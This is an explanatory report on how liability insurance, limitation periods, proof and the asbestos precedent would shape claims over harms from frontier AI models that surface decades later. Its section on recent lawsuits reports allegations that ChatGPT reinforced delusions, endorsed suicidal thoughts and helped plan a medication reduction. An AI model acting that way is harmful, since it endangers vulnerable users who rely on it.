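# Insuring frontier AI harms that surface decades after deployment

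## How liability insurance works when claims arrive years later

Liability insurance pays the damages that a company owes to people it has harmed, along with the cost of defending the company in court. Most claims reach the insurer within a few years of the harm, but some take decades, such as those over asbestos disease or chemical waste that seeps slowly into groundwater. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), may one day face late claims too, over harm that surfaces or becomes grounds for a lawsuit long after they released the system responsible. The cost would then fall on the developer if it still exists, its insurers, outside investors, a government, or the people harmed. Who bears it also affects how much reason the developer has to be careful now. No frontier AI claim is decades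 old yet, so the evidence has to come from older industries.

### From premium to payment

In June 2024 a group of neighborhood associations in Kirkland, Washington, began a year of general liability cover. AmGUARD Insurance Company's *Common Policy Declarations* (2024) lists a premium of $4,153. The insurer promised to pay damages for bodily injury and property damage up to a limit of $1 million for any one occurrence and $3 million for the year. It also agreed to defend the associations in court until judgments and settlements use up the limit. The yearly limit is more than 700 times the premium. An insurer can afford such a promise only because it makes the same promise to many customers, few of whom ever have a large claim.

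Insurers also limit what they promise to cover through deductibles and exclusions. A deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss from coverage. The Kirkland policy has many, including pollution, lead, radioactive matter and asbestos. Neighborhood associations are unlikely to be sued over asbestos, but the exclusion reflects what such cases once cost insurers.

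The insurer spends part of the premium immediately on commissions and staff, and invests the rest until claims fall due. *IRS Loss Reserve Discounting*, a paper for actuaries, works through the example of a medical malpractice policy. Of every $100 in premium, the insurer spends $30 on expenses and keeps $5 as profit. The remaining $65 earns 7 percent a year for five and a half years and grows to about $94, which pays the losses. Expenses and losses total $124 on a $100 premium, but the insurer still makes money. If the interest rate were 3 percent, the same $65 would grow to only about $76, far less than the $94 needed for losses.

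Insurers hold reserves to pay claims that people have already made and claims that they expect but have not yet heard about. They also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, under which another company covers an agreed share of the losses or everything above an agreed sum. When a claim comes in, the insurer investigates it, defends or settles the case, pays up to the policy limit and then collects from its reinsurers. If a reinsurer fails to pay, the insurer normally still owes the policyholder the full amount.

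### Long tails and heavy tails

Insurers and the US tax authority both classify lines of insurance by how long claims take to be paid. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2023-10* (2023) lists burglary and physical damage to cars as "short-tail" lines, and product liability and workers' compensation as "long-tail" ones. In the strict sense, long-tail liability is the extreme end of this range. Kenneth Abraham, a scholar of tort and insurance law, describes it in *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* as liability for conduct that causes latent injury or damage, which appears only many years later.

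In a heavy-tailed risk, rare losses are so large that they dominate the average, as with earthquakes. Writers on AI often use "long tail" for either heavy-tailed risks or claims that arrive late, but mentions of tails in the AI insurance literature mostly refer to size. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, write of "thickening tails" and "heavy-tailed loss distributions". They worry that the worst incidents are getting worse, and that a defect at one of the three companies behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Both problems can arise even if no claim takes 25 years to arrive. (The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a business interest in AI cover.)

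Late claims and very large losses also require different remedies. A modest claim that arrives late can be paid if the insurer is still solvent and the policy still applies. When a prompt loss is too large for one insurer's capital, the usual remedies are limits, reinsurance, pools and, above some level, the state. Extra capital does not help an injured person whose claim falls outside the policy's dates. The two problems can also occur together. IRMI's *How Does Liability Risk Modeling Work?* defines a liability catastrophe as correlated losses of $100 million or more that evolve over time, and gives asbestos as an example.

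### A product sold in 2026, a claim in 2051

Suppose a company sells a product in 2026. It begins to injure a user in 2030, nobody links the injury to the product for two decades, and the user sues in 2051. Which year's insurer pays?

Whether liability insurance covers a claim that arrives years later depends on the type of policy. Under an occurrence policy, the insurer pays for harm that happens during the policy period, whenever the claim is made. Under a claims-made policy, the insurer pays only for claims made during the policy period or a stated extension of it. The standard US general liability policy has come in both versions since a 1986 revision, which PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2017) calls one of the most controversial the form has had. Claims-made cover grew out of the liability crisis of the 1970s. The economist Neil Doherty writes in *Claims-Made and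 Reported Policies and Insurer Profitability in Medical Malpractice* that it was meant to reduce the uncertainty insurers could not diversify away in long-tail business, where claims can arrive years after the harm.

Suppose first that the company bought occurrence policies. The Kirkland policy, which uses the standard occurrence wording, covers an injury only if it "occurs during the policy period". The insurer of 2026 therefore owes nothing, even though the sale happened that year, because the product had not yet hurt anyone. The insurer of 2030 pays, two decades after its policy ended, up to a limit set in 2030 dollars. Its policy also covers any continuation of the injury in later years, provided the company did not know of the injury when the policy began. Whether the insurers of 2031 onwards also owe a share is a dispute over the coverage trigger, the event that decides which year's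 policy must pay.

Under a claims-made policy, the company's insurer in 2051 pays the claim, subject to conditions. Insurance Services Office's *Products/Completed Operations Liability Coverage Form* (1994), a standard US wording, excludes injury that occurred before a "retroactive date" if the policy has one. A company that has renewed every year and kept a retroactive date of 2030 or earlier has cover. But by 2051 insurers may have come to suspect the product is harmful. At any renewal before the claim arrives, an insurer could raise the price, set a later retroactive date or exclude the product. It could also decline to renew, for which the form requires 30 days' notice.

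According to the trade magazine Insurance Journal (2007), insurers would probably not still be paying for asbestos if claims-made forms had covered it. The disease would have been the same, so someone else would have borne the cost. General liability buyers have mostly stayed with occurrence cover. Claims-made forms are common in professional liability but have seen only limited use in general liability, according to Insurance Practice's *Section 10.23 Claims-Made Form* (2015).

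A company that gives up a claims-made policy can get an extended reporting period, or extra time for claims to arrive. According to Progressive Commercial's *What is extended reporting period insurance?*, insurers sometimes call the unlimited kind "tail coverage", where "tail" again refers to time. The Insurance Services Office form gives 60 days free, or five years for claims from an occurrence the company has reported by the end of those 60 days. The company can also buy an unlimited extension for at most 200 percent of the annual premium if it asks within the same 60 days.

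Even an unlimited extension of the time to report claims often won't help with a claim made in 2051, because it applies only to injury that happened before the policy ended. A company that dropped its cover at the end of 2026 and bought the extension would get nothing, since the injury began in 2030. If it dropped its cover at the end of 2030, the extension would cover at least the injury suffered by then. But the company would have had to request it by the start of March 2031, twenty years before anyone knew there was anything to claim for.

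| What happened to the cover | Occurrence policies | Claims-made policies |
|---|---|---|
| Company renewed every year through 2051 | Insurer of 2030 pays | Insurer of 2051 pays, if the retroactive date is early enough and no exclusion applies |
| Company stopped buying at the end of 2026 | No insurer pays | No insurer pays, even with an unlimited extension |
| Company stopped buying at the end of 2030 | Insurer of 2030 pays | Insurer of 2030 pays only if the company bought the unlimited extension |
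| Company renewed throughout, but the insurer of 2030 failed in 2040 | Company probably bears the loss | Insurer of 2051 pays, on the same conditions as in the first row |

If the company has gone bankrupt by 2051, its insurer still has to pay, because under the standard form the policyholder's insolvency does not end the insurer's obligations. A failed insurer is a bigger problem. US states have guaranty funds that pay some of the claims failed insurers leave behind, but the deadlines for filing those claims are short. *Guaranty Fund Bar Dates* (2025), from the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds, lists deadlines of 18 to 25 months from the liquidation order in many states, or less if the court sets an earlier date. Louisiana allows up to five years. If the insurer of 2030 went into liquidation in 2040, even Louisiana's deadline would have passed by the end of 2045. New Jersey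 and Pennsylvania set no deadline for workers' compensation claims, which shows that legislators could change the short deadlines elsewhere.

The funds also pay too little to matter for a large company. The model law of the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds caps most claims at $300,000 and the total for one policyholder at $10 million per insolvency. The organization's *Claims Parameters* (2025) lists the same $300,000 cap for Pennsylvania and a $150,000 cap for Oklahoma. Some states also exclude wealthy policyholders. Under the State of Illinois' *2022 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2022), the fund rejects claims by or against a policyholder worth more than $25 million, a threshold the large frontier AI developers far exceed. The fund makes an exception for injured people when that policyholder is itself insolvent.

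If an insurer has failed, a company with several years of occurrence cover may be able to collect from another. Hoke explains in *The Future of Mass-Tort Long-Tail Litigation* that some states let the company collect the whole claim from any one insurer whose policy applies, up to that policy's limit. Other states divide the claim by time, and there the company may have to bear the failed insurer's share.

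### Reserves for claims nobody has made

At the end of 2030, the insurer in the example has to set money aside for injuries that have happened but nobody has reported. Actuaries estimate the amount from the pace of earlier claims. According to IRS figures from 2001, insurers had paid only about 2 percent of their occurrence-based medical malpractice losses by the end of the first year and 6.5 percent by the end of the second. An insurer that had paid $1 million after two years would therefore expect to pay about $15 million in total. If the true share were 5 percent instead of 6.5, the total would be $20 million, and the reserve would be about $5 million too small.

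Unlike a familiar kind of claim with decades of data, a new kind of harm may have no pattern to scale up, and the record of claims can stay blank for twenty years. The usual payment patterns are also too short. The 2023 IRS discount factors imply that insurers finish paying occurrence-based product liability losses about 12 years after the year of the accident. For the injury of 2030, that would be 2042, nine years before the lawsuit. The standard claims-made form includes the sentence "Amounts reserved are based on our judgment," which applies even to claims already on the books.

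When a reserve proves too low, the insurer has to top it up from current profits or capital, because it cannot collect more premium on policies it sold long ago. It can charge new customers more, but they did not cause the shortfall and can buy from a competitor that doesn't have one. If the shortfall exceeds the insurer's capital, the insurer fails, which is why regulators set capital rules. Smaller shortfalls are routine. The *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, found that commercial liability reserves were still under pressure from "social inflation", in which claim costs rise faster than general prices, for instance because juries award more.

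### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers have long used a rough checklist to decide whether they can cover a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses eight criteria from Berliner (1982) into six. Losses should be accidental, and the insurer should be able to calculate their chance and likely size. Losses should also be independent of one another, so that customers don't all have them in the same year. The largest possible loss should be limited, and the premium should be affordable for the customer but high enough to sustain the insurer. The policyholder should not cause losses on purpose or become careless because it is insured.

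Delay mainly makes it harder to calculate the right price. An insurer that charges too little for fire cover finds out within a year or two, but one that charges too little in 2030 for harms that take decades to surface might not find out until 2051, after selling twenty more years of policies at the wrong price. The law can also change in the meantime. Abraham argues in a more recent article, which John Goldberg reviewed for Jotwell in March 2026, that nobody in law foresaw mass injury litigation or the toxic-waste cleanup liability that Congress created in 1980. Goldberg is only partly convinced, since some scholars were asking whether class actions could handle "mass torts" even before the federal class action rule changed in 1966. His objection seems fair, but an insurer can't set a price from a general sense that lawsuits might grow.

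According to the same review, insurers also weakened the protection of annual limits around 1960, when they widened their standard wording to cover harm that builds up over time as well as one-off accidents. An injury that continues from 2030 through 2050 spans 21 policy years. If a court lets the claimant draw on all of them, a $1 million annual limit becomes $21 million of cover.

Losses from AI are already less independent than insurers need, even when claims arrive promptly. Leung and colleagues single out the reliance of many businesses on the same few models as the clearest new obstacle to insurability, because one upstream failure can cause losses for many insurers' customers at once. Delay makes this worse because the number of victims keeps growing while a defect stays hidden.

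Late harms meet the other criteria better. A late harm can be as accidental as a prompt one, although a maker that learns of the danger and keeps selling may lose its cover, since the standard forms exclude injury that the policyholder expected. Delay also helps a little with price. At the 2.67 percent interest rate that the IRS used for 2022, about 57 cents invested today would pay a dollar in 21 years. But nobody knows whether the bill will be one dollar or ten, and a cautious insurer charges more for that uncertainty.

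Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that it grows with the amount of cover, and that insurers limit it with deductibles, monitoring, individually priced premiums and refusals to insure. A company without insurance can also have little incentive to take care if it is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Once the damages exceed its assets, further harm costs it nothing. Experience rating, one form of individual pricing, sets a policyholder's premium by its own past claims. This suits a delivery fleet, whose crashes reach the insurer within weeks, but the company in the example would have had a clean record until 2051.

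## Which AI harms could surface late, and who could still be sued

Like the company in the 2051 example, a frontier AI developer could end up in court over something it released a generation earlier. Whether the plaintiff could still win depends largely on why the harm took so long to surface.

### Why an AI harm might surface late

Some injuries develop slowly. A child who confides in a chatbot every day from the age of nine might have trouble forming relationships as an adult, and a doctor might connect the two only when the patient is thirty. There is no long-term evidence for this yet. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits in which eight US states accuse OpenAI of building dependency and harming critical thinking, but the complaints focus on physical harm such as suicide and violence, which tends to surface quickly. Social media is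 the closest precedent. In August 2026, nearly 16 years after Instagram launched, Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of its services, although much of that delay probably came from slow research and litigation.

Other harms come from defects that nobody notices. In 2014 a programmer discovered Shellshock, a security flaw that had been in the human-written code of Bash, a program on most Linux and Mac computers, since 1989. AI-written code hasn't existed for 25 years, but a similar delay seems possible for it, and for a bridge design or a hospital's dosing rule that came from a model. AI could also expose old defects sooner. Trout and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. But such models could also bring many claims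 in the same year.

A developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run it. The argument that somebody could use a model from 2027 to help make a toxin in 2050 is fairly weak, because an attacker would probably have better models to choose from by then. A flaw that passes into medical software built on the old weights seems a likelier source of late claims.

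A sudden disaster can also cause illness long afterwards. Doctors were still diagnosing cancers in World Trade Center rescue workers more than twenty years after the attack. If an attacker used an AI model to plan a chemical release, survivors might similarly develop lung disease or cancer decades later. No AI-caused disaster of this kind has happened.

Finally, people may know about the conduct for years before the law treats it as wrongful. Congress made polluters liable for past conduct with its 1980 cleanup law. More recently, New York and California opened temporary windows for adults to sue over childhood sexual abuse, even where the deadline had passed decades earlier. A legislature in 2045 could do the same for people who used companion chatbots as children.

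For AI, the evidence shows only that liability law is unsettled. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

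### Deadlines in Europe

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU on 1 March 2027, and a user who has fallen ill sues 25 years later. Two kinds of deadline could bar the claim. A limitation period gives the injured person a set time to sue. Under a discovery rule, that time starts only when the person knew, or should have known, about the injury and its cause. A statute of repose starts at a fixed event, usually the sale, and can end a claim before the injury occurs.

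The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets two time limits. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they should have known about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Separately, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was latent and the person could not sue within ten. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, the extension requires medical evidence that the symptoms were slow to emerge. The user's last chance to sue therefore comes around 1 March 2052.

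The longer deadline applies only to personal injury, which includes medically recognized psychological harm. If flawed code from the same model destroys a family's photographs in 2038, the family can no longer claim. A business cannot claim under the directive because only natural persons can, and the directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes.

Within those limits, the directive favours claimants. It makes manufacturers liable without fault and lists software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that recital 13 treats AI developers as manufacturers. A developer can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. Free and open-source software is exempt only if the supplier acts outside a commercial activity, so a company that publishes weights as part of its business may not qualify.

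A "substantial modification" starts a new ten-year or 25-year period for the modified product, and anyone who makes such a modification outside the developer's control becomes the manufacturer. This could matter a lot for models that developers revise every few weeks, because courts would have to decide which version went on the market when.

The new law applies only to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which has a ten-year cut-off and no extension for latent injury. A person who falls ill in 2040 because of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could not use the 25-year rule.

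Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the date. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the October press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

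Late adoption leaves a gap, because an EU directive doesn't normally create duties for private companies until national law implements it. An Austrian harmed by a model released during the gap may have to rely on the old ten-year rule, unless Austria's eventual law applies retroactively.

### Deadlines in the United States

Deadlines for suing vary widely among US states. California generally allows two years to sue for personal injury, applies a discovery rule and pauses the deadline for children until they turn 18. It has no general statute of repose for products. Texas bars most product claims 15 years after the sale but makes an exception for diseases whose symptoms appear later. Tennessee allows at most ten years from the first purchase, with exceptions for asbestos and silicone breast implants and some extra time for children.

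The table applies these rules to an adult who bought access to the model on the day of its release and sues in February 2052, promptly after discovering the harm.

| Law | Slow-developing illness | Damage to personal property |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | In time, by a few weeks | Too late since March 2037 |
| California | In time | In time |
| Texas | In time if the exposure came before March 2042 and the symptoms after it | Too late since March 2042 |
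| Tennessee | Too late since March 2037 at the latest | Too late since March 2037 at the latest |

Texas and Tennessee count the time limit from a sale or purchase, and it isn't clear how that applies to a free chatbot. Whether a chatbot is a product is also less settled in the United States than in the EU. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a maker of companion chatbots, where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations.

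### Proof after 25 years

A claimant who meets the deadline still has to show that the model caused the harm. Asbestos claimants sometimes had a signature disease, one with hardly any other cause. Depression and anxiety have many causes, and statistics may not help claimants prove that a chatbot caused their illness, even if it did injure people.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 adults who did not use a chatbot heavily as children develop a disorder, compared with 150 of every 1,000 who did. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the chatbot caused about 50 of those 150 cases. But nobody can tell which 50, so each of the 150 people can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused their disorder. A court that asks whether the chatbot was more likely than not the cause would reject all 150 claims, including the 50 valid ones. Claimants relying on statistics alone could win only if the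 chatbot had more than doubled the risk.

The claimant must also identify the right company. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters often couldn't find out who had made their mothers' pills, so the California Supreme Court let them sue several manufacturers and divided the damages by market share. Those manufacturers had all used the same formula, whereas AI models differ from one another and one person may have used several. But there are only a few frontier developers, which would narrow the claimant's search.

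Records would settle many of these questions, but they may not survive. EU data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, which pushes developers to delete the conversations that a claimant in 2052 would need. Testing an old model requires its weights, plus the instructions and safety filters used with it at the time. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models, but only for as long as the company exists. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This makes sense for claims made promptly, but investigators of a late claim would arrive after the evidence had gone.

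The European Union's directive makes proof easier for claimants. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, a court must presume whichever the claimant shows to be likely. The developer can rebut the presumption. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language about difficulty. A court also presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, but the developer has to disclose only evidence at its disposal. If it had routinely deleted its logs in 2030, it would have nothing to disclose, and this second presumption might not apply.

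Under the directive, the developer can also escape liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In an August 2026 update, the law firm Covington (2025) lists nine states that are keeping this state-of-the-art defence, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft leaves it out.

For software, the relevant knowledge includes what scientists learn while the developer still controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that hosts a model until 2032 would therefore probably be judged by what researchers knew by then. The defence also looks weak for harms that people already allege. After the suits of 2025 and 2026, a developer could hardly claim in 2052 that nobody in 2027 had thought of the risk to suicidal users. The defence would work better for a harm that nobody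 has yet imagined, which is also the hardest kind for an insurer to price.

### Who is left to sue

Many of today's developers may not exist in 2052. If one company merges into another, the surviving company normally takes on the other's liabilities. A company that buys only the models and equipment usually doesn't, although some states make exceptions.

A dissolved company is harder to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law generally allows new suits against a dissolved corporation for only three years. But in 2013 the state's supreme court held that asbestos claimants could still pursue the unused insurance of a company that had dissolved in 1999, by asking a court to appoint a receiver. An old occurrence policy could therefore be the only asset left to collect from. A claims-made policy would be of little use, because a dissolved company would have stopped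 renewing it.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorized representative in the EU are also liable, which gives EU claimants more defendants to sue. If every liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, member states may use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but the directive doesn't require them to set any up.

The defendant may also be someone other than the developer. If an engineer relies on a model and designs a faulty bridge, the engineer is the obvious person to sue. In Howden Re's discussion *AI liability in casualty* (2026), a reinsurance broker calls much of London's AI liability "just negligence with an AI label on it". Such claims would go to the professional's insurer, whose policies already cover this sort of mistake.

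### Claims so far have come quickly

Some lawsuits over chatbots have been filed within a year of the death at issue. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 sued the same year, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

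A San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI in January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves.

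On 14 October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, which the group expects to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits the same day, following one from Florida in June. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, so their suits don't depend on proving each user's injury as a private claim does. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families still don't know whether the law will hold OpenAI responsible.

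OpenAI is contesting foreseeability even over recent events. It has asked a Florida court to dismiss a woman's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. If that argument succeeds for a conversation from last year, a claimant suing over a 25-year-old conversation has little hope of winning.

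The quick AI claims so far are only weak evidence that late claims are mostly a theoretical worry. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so any injury from it that has surfaced did so within about four years. The early record would consist of fast harms whether or not slower ones were on the way.

Late harm is hard to prove, which is a better reason to doubt that insurers will face large bills for it. A slow psychological injury with many possible causes, no surviving logs and a defunct developer would probably never lead to a payment. Insurers could still have costs, because they usually pay to defend customers against even weak claims, and a company with thousands of pending suits may settle without proof in each one.

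Illnesses that follow a sudden disaster are the most likely to produce payable claims. Investigators would collect evidence at once, and doctors could register the people exposed while everyone still remembered where they had been. Someone whose chatbot use slowly damaged their mental health would have no such record and might never suspect the cause, so they or their family would bear the loss.

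## Asbestos claims and the insurers they nearly ruined

Victims of slow-developing injuries are sometimes compensated. Asbestos, a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral, caused cancers and lung diseases that often took decades to appear, and companies and their insurers have paid tens of billions of dollars for them. Much of the money came from ordinary liability policies that insurers had priced without considering such claims.

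### What the manufacturers knew

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until lung disease disabled him in 1969. He testified that at the end of the workday he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls". His fellow workers believed the dust dissolved in the lungs. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered this testimony alongside half a century of medical research.

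In 1924 a doctor in England identified asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in someone who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years. By the mid-1930s, according to the judges, the hazard was common knowledge in medicine. A 1945 survey of US Navy shipyards found only three cases among insulation workers and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years after the first exposure. Two decades later, Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union around New York and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. Among those with more than forty years in the trade, over 90 percent had abnormalities. A health survey of today's chatbot users would likewise be too early to detect harms that take decades to appear.

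No manufacturer warned Borel during his career, and none tested what its products did to the people who installed them. He sued eleven companies in October 1969 and died before the trial. A jury put the damages at $79,436. Four companies had already settled for a total of about $20,900, and the trial court held the six remaining companies jointly and severally liable for the rest, so Borel's widow could collect all of it from any one of them. The appeals court upheld the verdict. It said that manufacturers must know what an expert would know about their products and have a duty to test them. It also accepted that nobody could tell which exposure had made Borel ill.

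### From one verdict to 730,000 claimants

Other workers soon brought similar suits. Forty-Eight Insulations, a manufacturer that had stopped using asbestos in 1970, faced 251 of them when a trial court ruled on its insurance in 1978. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980), the number passed 800 by the end of that year and 1,370 by the following summer.

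RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005) estimated that about 730,000 people had filed claims by the end of 2002. They had named at least 8,400 defendants, from 75 of the 83 industries in the US government's classification. Many of these companies had little to do with asbestos. The tire maker Goodyear spent $19.3 million, or about $200 a suit, defending around 97,000 suits, according to Claims Journal's *Solution to Growing Asbestos Crisis May be on the Way* (2003).

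Legal deadlines, which exist partly to keep out old claims, led many people to sue earlier. People with scarred lungs but no symptoms often had to sue within a few years of learning about the scarring or lose the right to sue. By the late 1990s, more than 90 percent of new claims were for conditions other than cancer. Some courts set up inactive dockets, where people could register a claim and wait without payment until they became ill.

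Insurers could not have predicted the number of asbestos claims from medical forecasts alone, and even an insurer that relied on an accurate forecast could have set aside far too little money. A 1982 study projected about 229,000 deaths from asbestos-related cancers between 1985 and 2009, while another put the figure at around 40,000. RAND found that the higher study's projections for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, were very close to the recorded cases. It concluded that the unexpected surge in lawsuits probably came from changes in who chose to sue.

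### Bankruptcy and the trusts

Johns-Manville, until then the lead defendant, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, which halted the suits against it. Its reorganization created a trust to pay asbestos victims, and in 1994 Congress wrote a similar arrangement into section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code. A company using this section puts money or shares into a trust. The court then bars asbestos suits against the company, and anyone with a claim must apply to the trust instead, including people who fall ill decades later. At least 75 percent of the current claimants who vote must support the plan, and a court-appointed representative negotiates for those who don't yet know they will be ill.

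The trusts have often run short of money. RAND found that many pay only a small fraction of a claim's agreed value, and in 2001 the Manville trust cut its payments to 5 percent. Its managers had to set payments for people who were already dying, without knowing how many more would apply over the next forty years. A company that pays out its profits before claims arrive leaves even less for a trust to distribute.

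Lawyers also tried to settle future claims without bankruptcy. About twenty major defendants negotiated a class settlement that would have bound people who had not yet sued, but the US Supreme Court rejected it in 1997. The Court rejected a similar settlement with another manufacturer in 1999. Claims then surged, and 36 companies filed for bankruptcy between 2000 and mid-2004, as many as in the 1980s and 1990s combined.

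After each bankruptcy, claimants' lawyers pursued companies with weaker links to the original wrongdoing. This kept some money going to victims, but RAND warned that it weakened the law's deterrent effect. Executives have little reason to be more careful if they think their liability doesn't depend much on how careful they were.

### Who got the money, and what insurers still owe

By the end of 2002, defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos litigation. RAND estimated that $21 billion of this went to defending claims and to disputes among the defendants and insurers. Another $19 billion went to claimants' lawyers and other legal expenses. Victims and their families kept about $30 billion, or 42 percent.

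That was slightly better than the 37 cents on the dollar that RAND researchers had found twenty years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Suits Become More Widespread*. But people with lung cancer and mesothelioma received little more than a third of all payouts. Efforts to direct money to the sickest claimants increased after 2002 (American Academy of Actuaries, 2006).

Estimates of the final bill kept rising. Insurance Journal reported in 2001 that the actuarial firm Tillinghast-Towers Perrin had raised its estimate of asbestos losses to between $55 billion and $65 billion. In 2012, the credit rating agency AM Best put US insurers' eventual losses at $85 billion (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*). Carrier Management (2016) quotes the agency as saying that there was "no way of knowing where the end is", partly because medical treatment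 had improved.

The newest estimate of insurers' asbestos losses is $100 billion after reinsurance. AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, which uses figures to the end of 2024, left that estimate unchanged and calculated that insurers had already paid or reserved for 97 percent of their combined asbestos and pollution losses. Still, insurers recorded another $1.5 billion of asbestos losses in 2024, up 37 percent in a year, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos losses hit five-year high with a surge to $1.5bn*. Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025) reports that a few large insurers accounted for most of the rise. Insurers were still finding their reserves too small about half a century after asbestos use peaked in the mid-1970s.

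### Which year's insurer pays?

Whether the manufacturers' occurrence policies paid depended on when the injury happened. That date is obvious for a car crash, but for a disease that develops over thirty years, insurers and manufacturers fought over which event triggered coverage.

At first, many insurers accepted a broad reading of their asbestos coverage that was expensive for them. In April 1977, senior claims executives from eighteen insurers met to discuss asbestos. A majority concluded that every policy from first exposure to diagnosis applied, and that any one of the insurers could owe the full amount, according to *Asbestos Coverage* by Blank Rome, a law firm that represents policyholders. The agreement didn't last, and in the Forty-Eight case the trial court found that many of the insurers then arguing for a narrower rule had originally accepted a broader one.

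The courts chose three different rules within two years for deciding which insurers had to pay. The Sixth Circuit applied the exposure rule, under which an insurer pays if the worker was inhaling asbestos during its policy period. It relied on medical testimony that the fibers begin to damage lung tissue soon after someone inhales them. In *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), the First Circuit chose the manifestation rule, under which an insurer pays if the disease became diagnosable during its policy period. One expert testified that more than 90 percent of city dwellers have some scarring from asbestos, and the judges doubted that people with such tiny scars would say they had an injury.

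The broadest rule came from the D.C. Circuit's *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981). Keene had made asbestos insulation from 1948 to 1972 and faced more than 6,000 lawsuits. The judges held that inhaling the fibers, carrying them in the lungs and developing a recognizable disease all counted as injury. Under this rule, which lawyers call the continuous trigger, every policy in force from first exposure to diagnosis applies.

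The judges had a practical reason for rejecting manifestation as the only trigger. By about 1976 insurers knew that thousands of people would fall ill, and they stopped selling adequate asbestos cover. If only the policy in force at diagnosis counted, insurers could avoid paying most claims by declining to renew policies once those claims became predictable. Exposure was also inadequate as the only trigger, because a manufacturer would then have no cover for a hidden illness that began before it first bought insurance.

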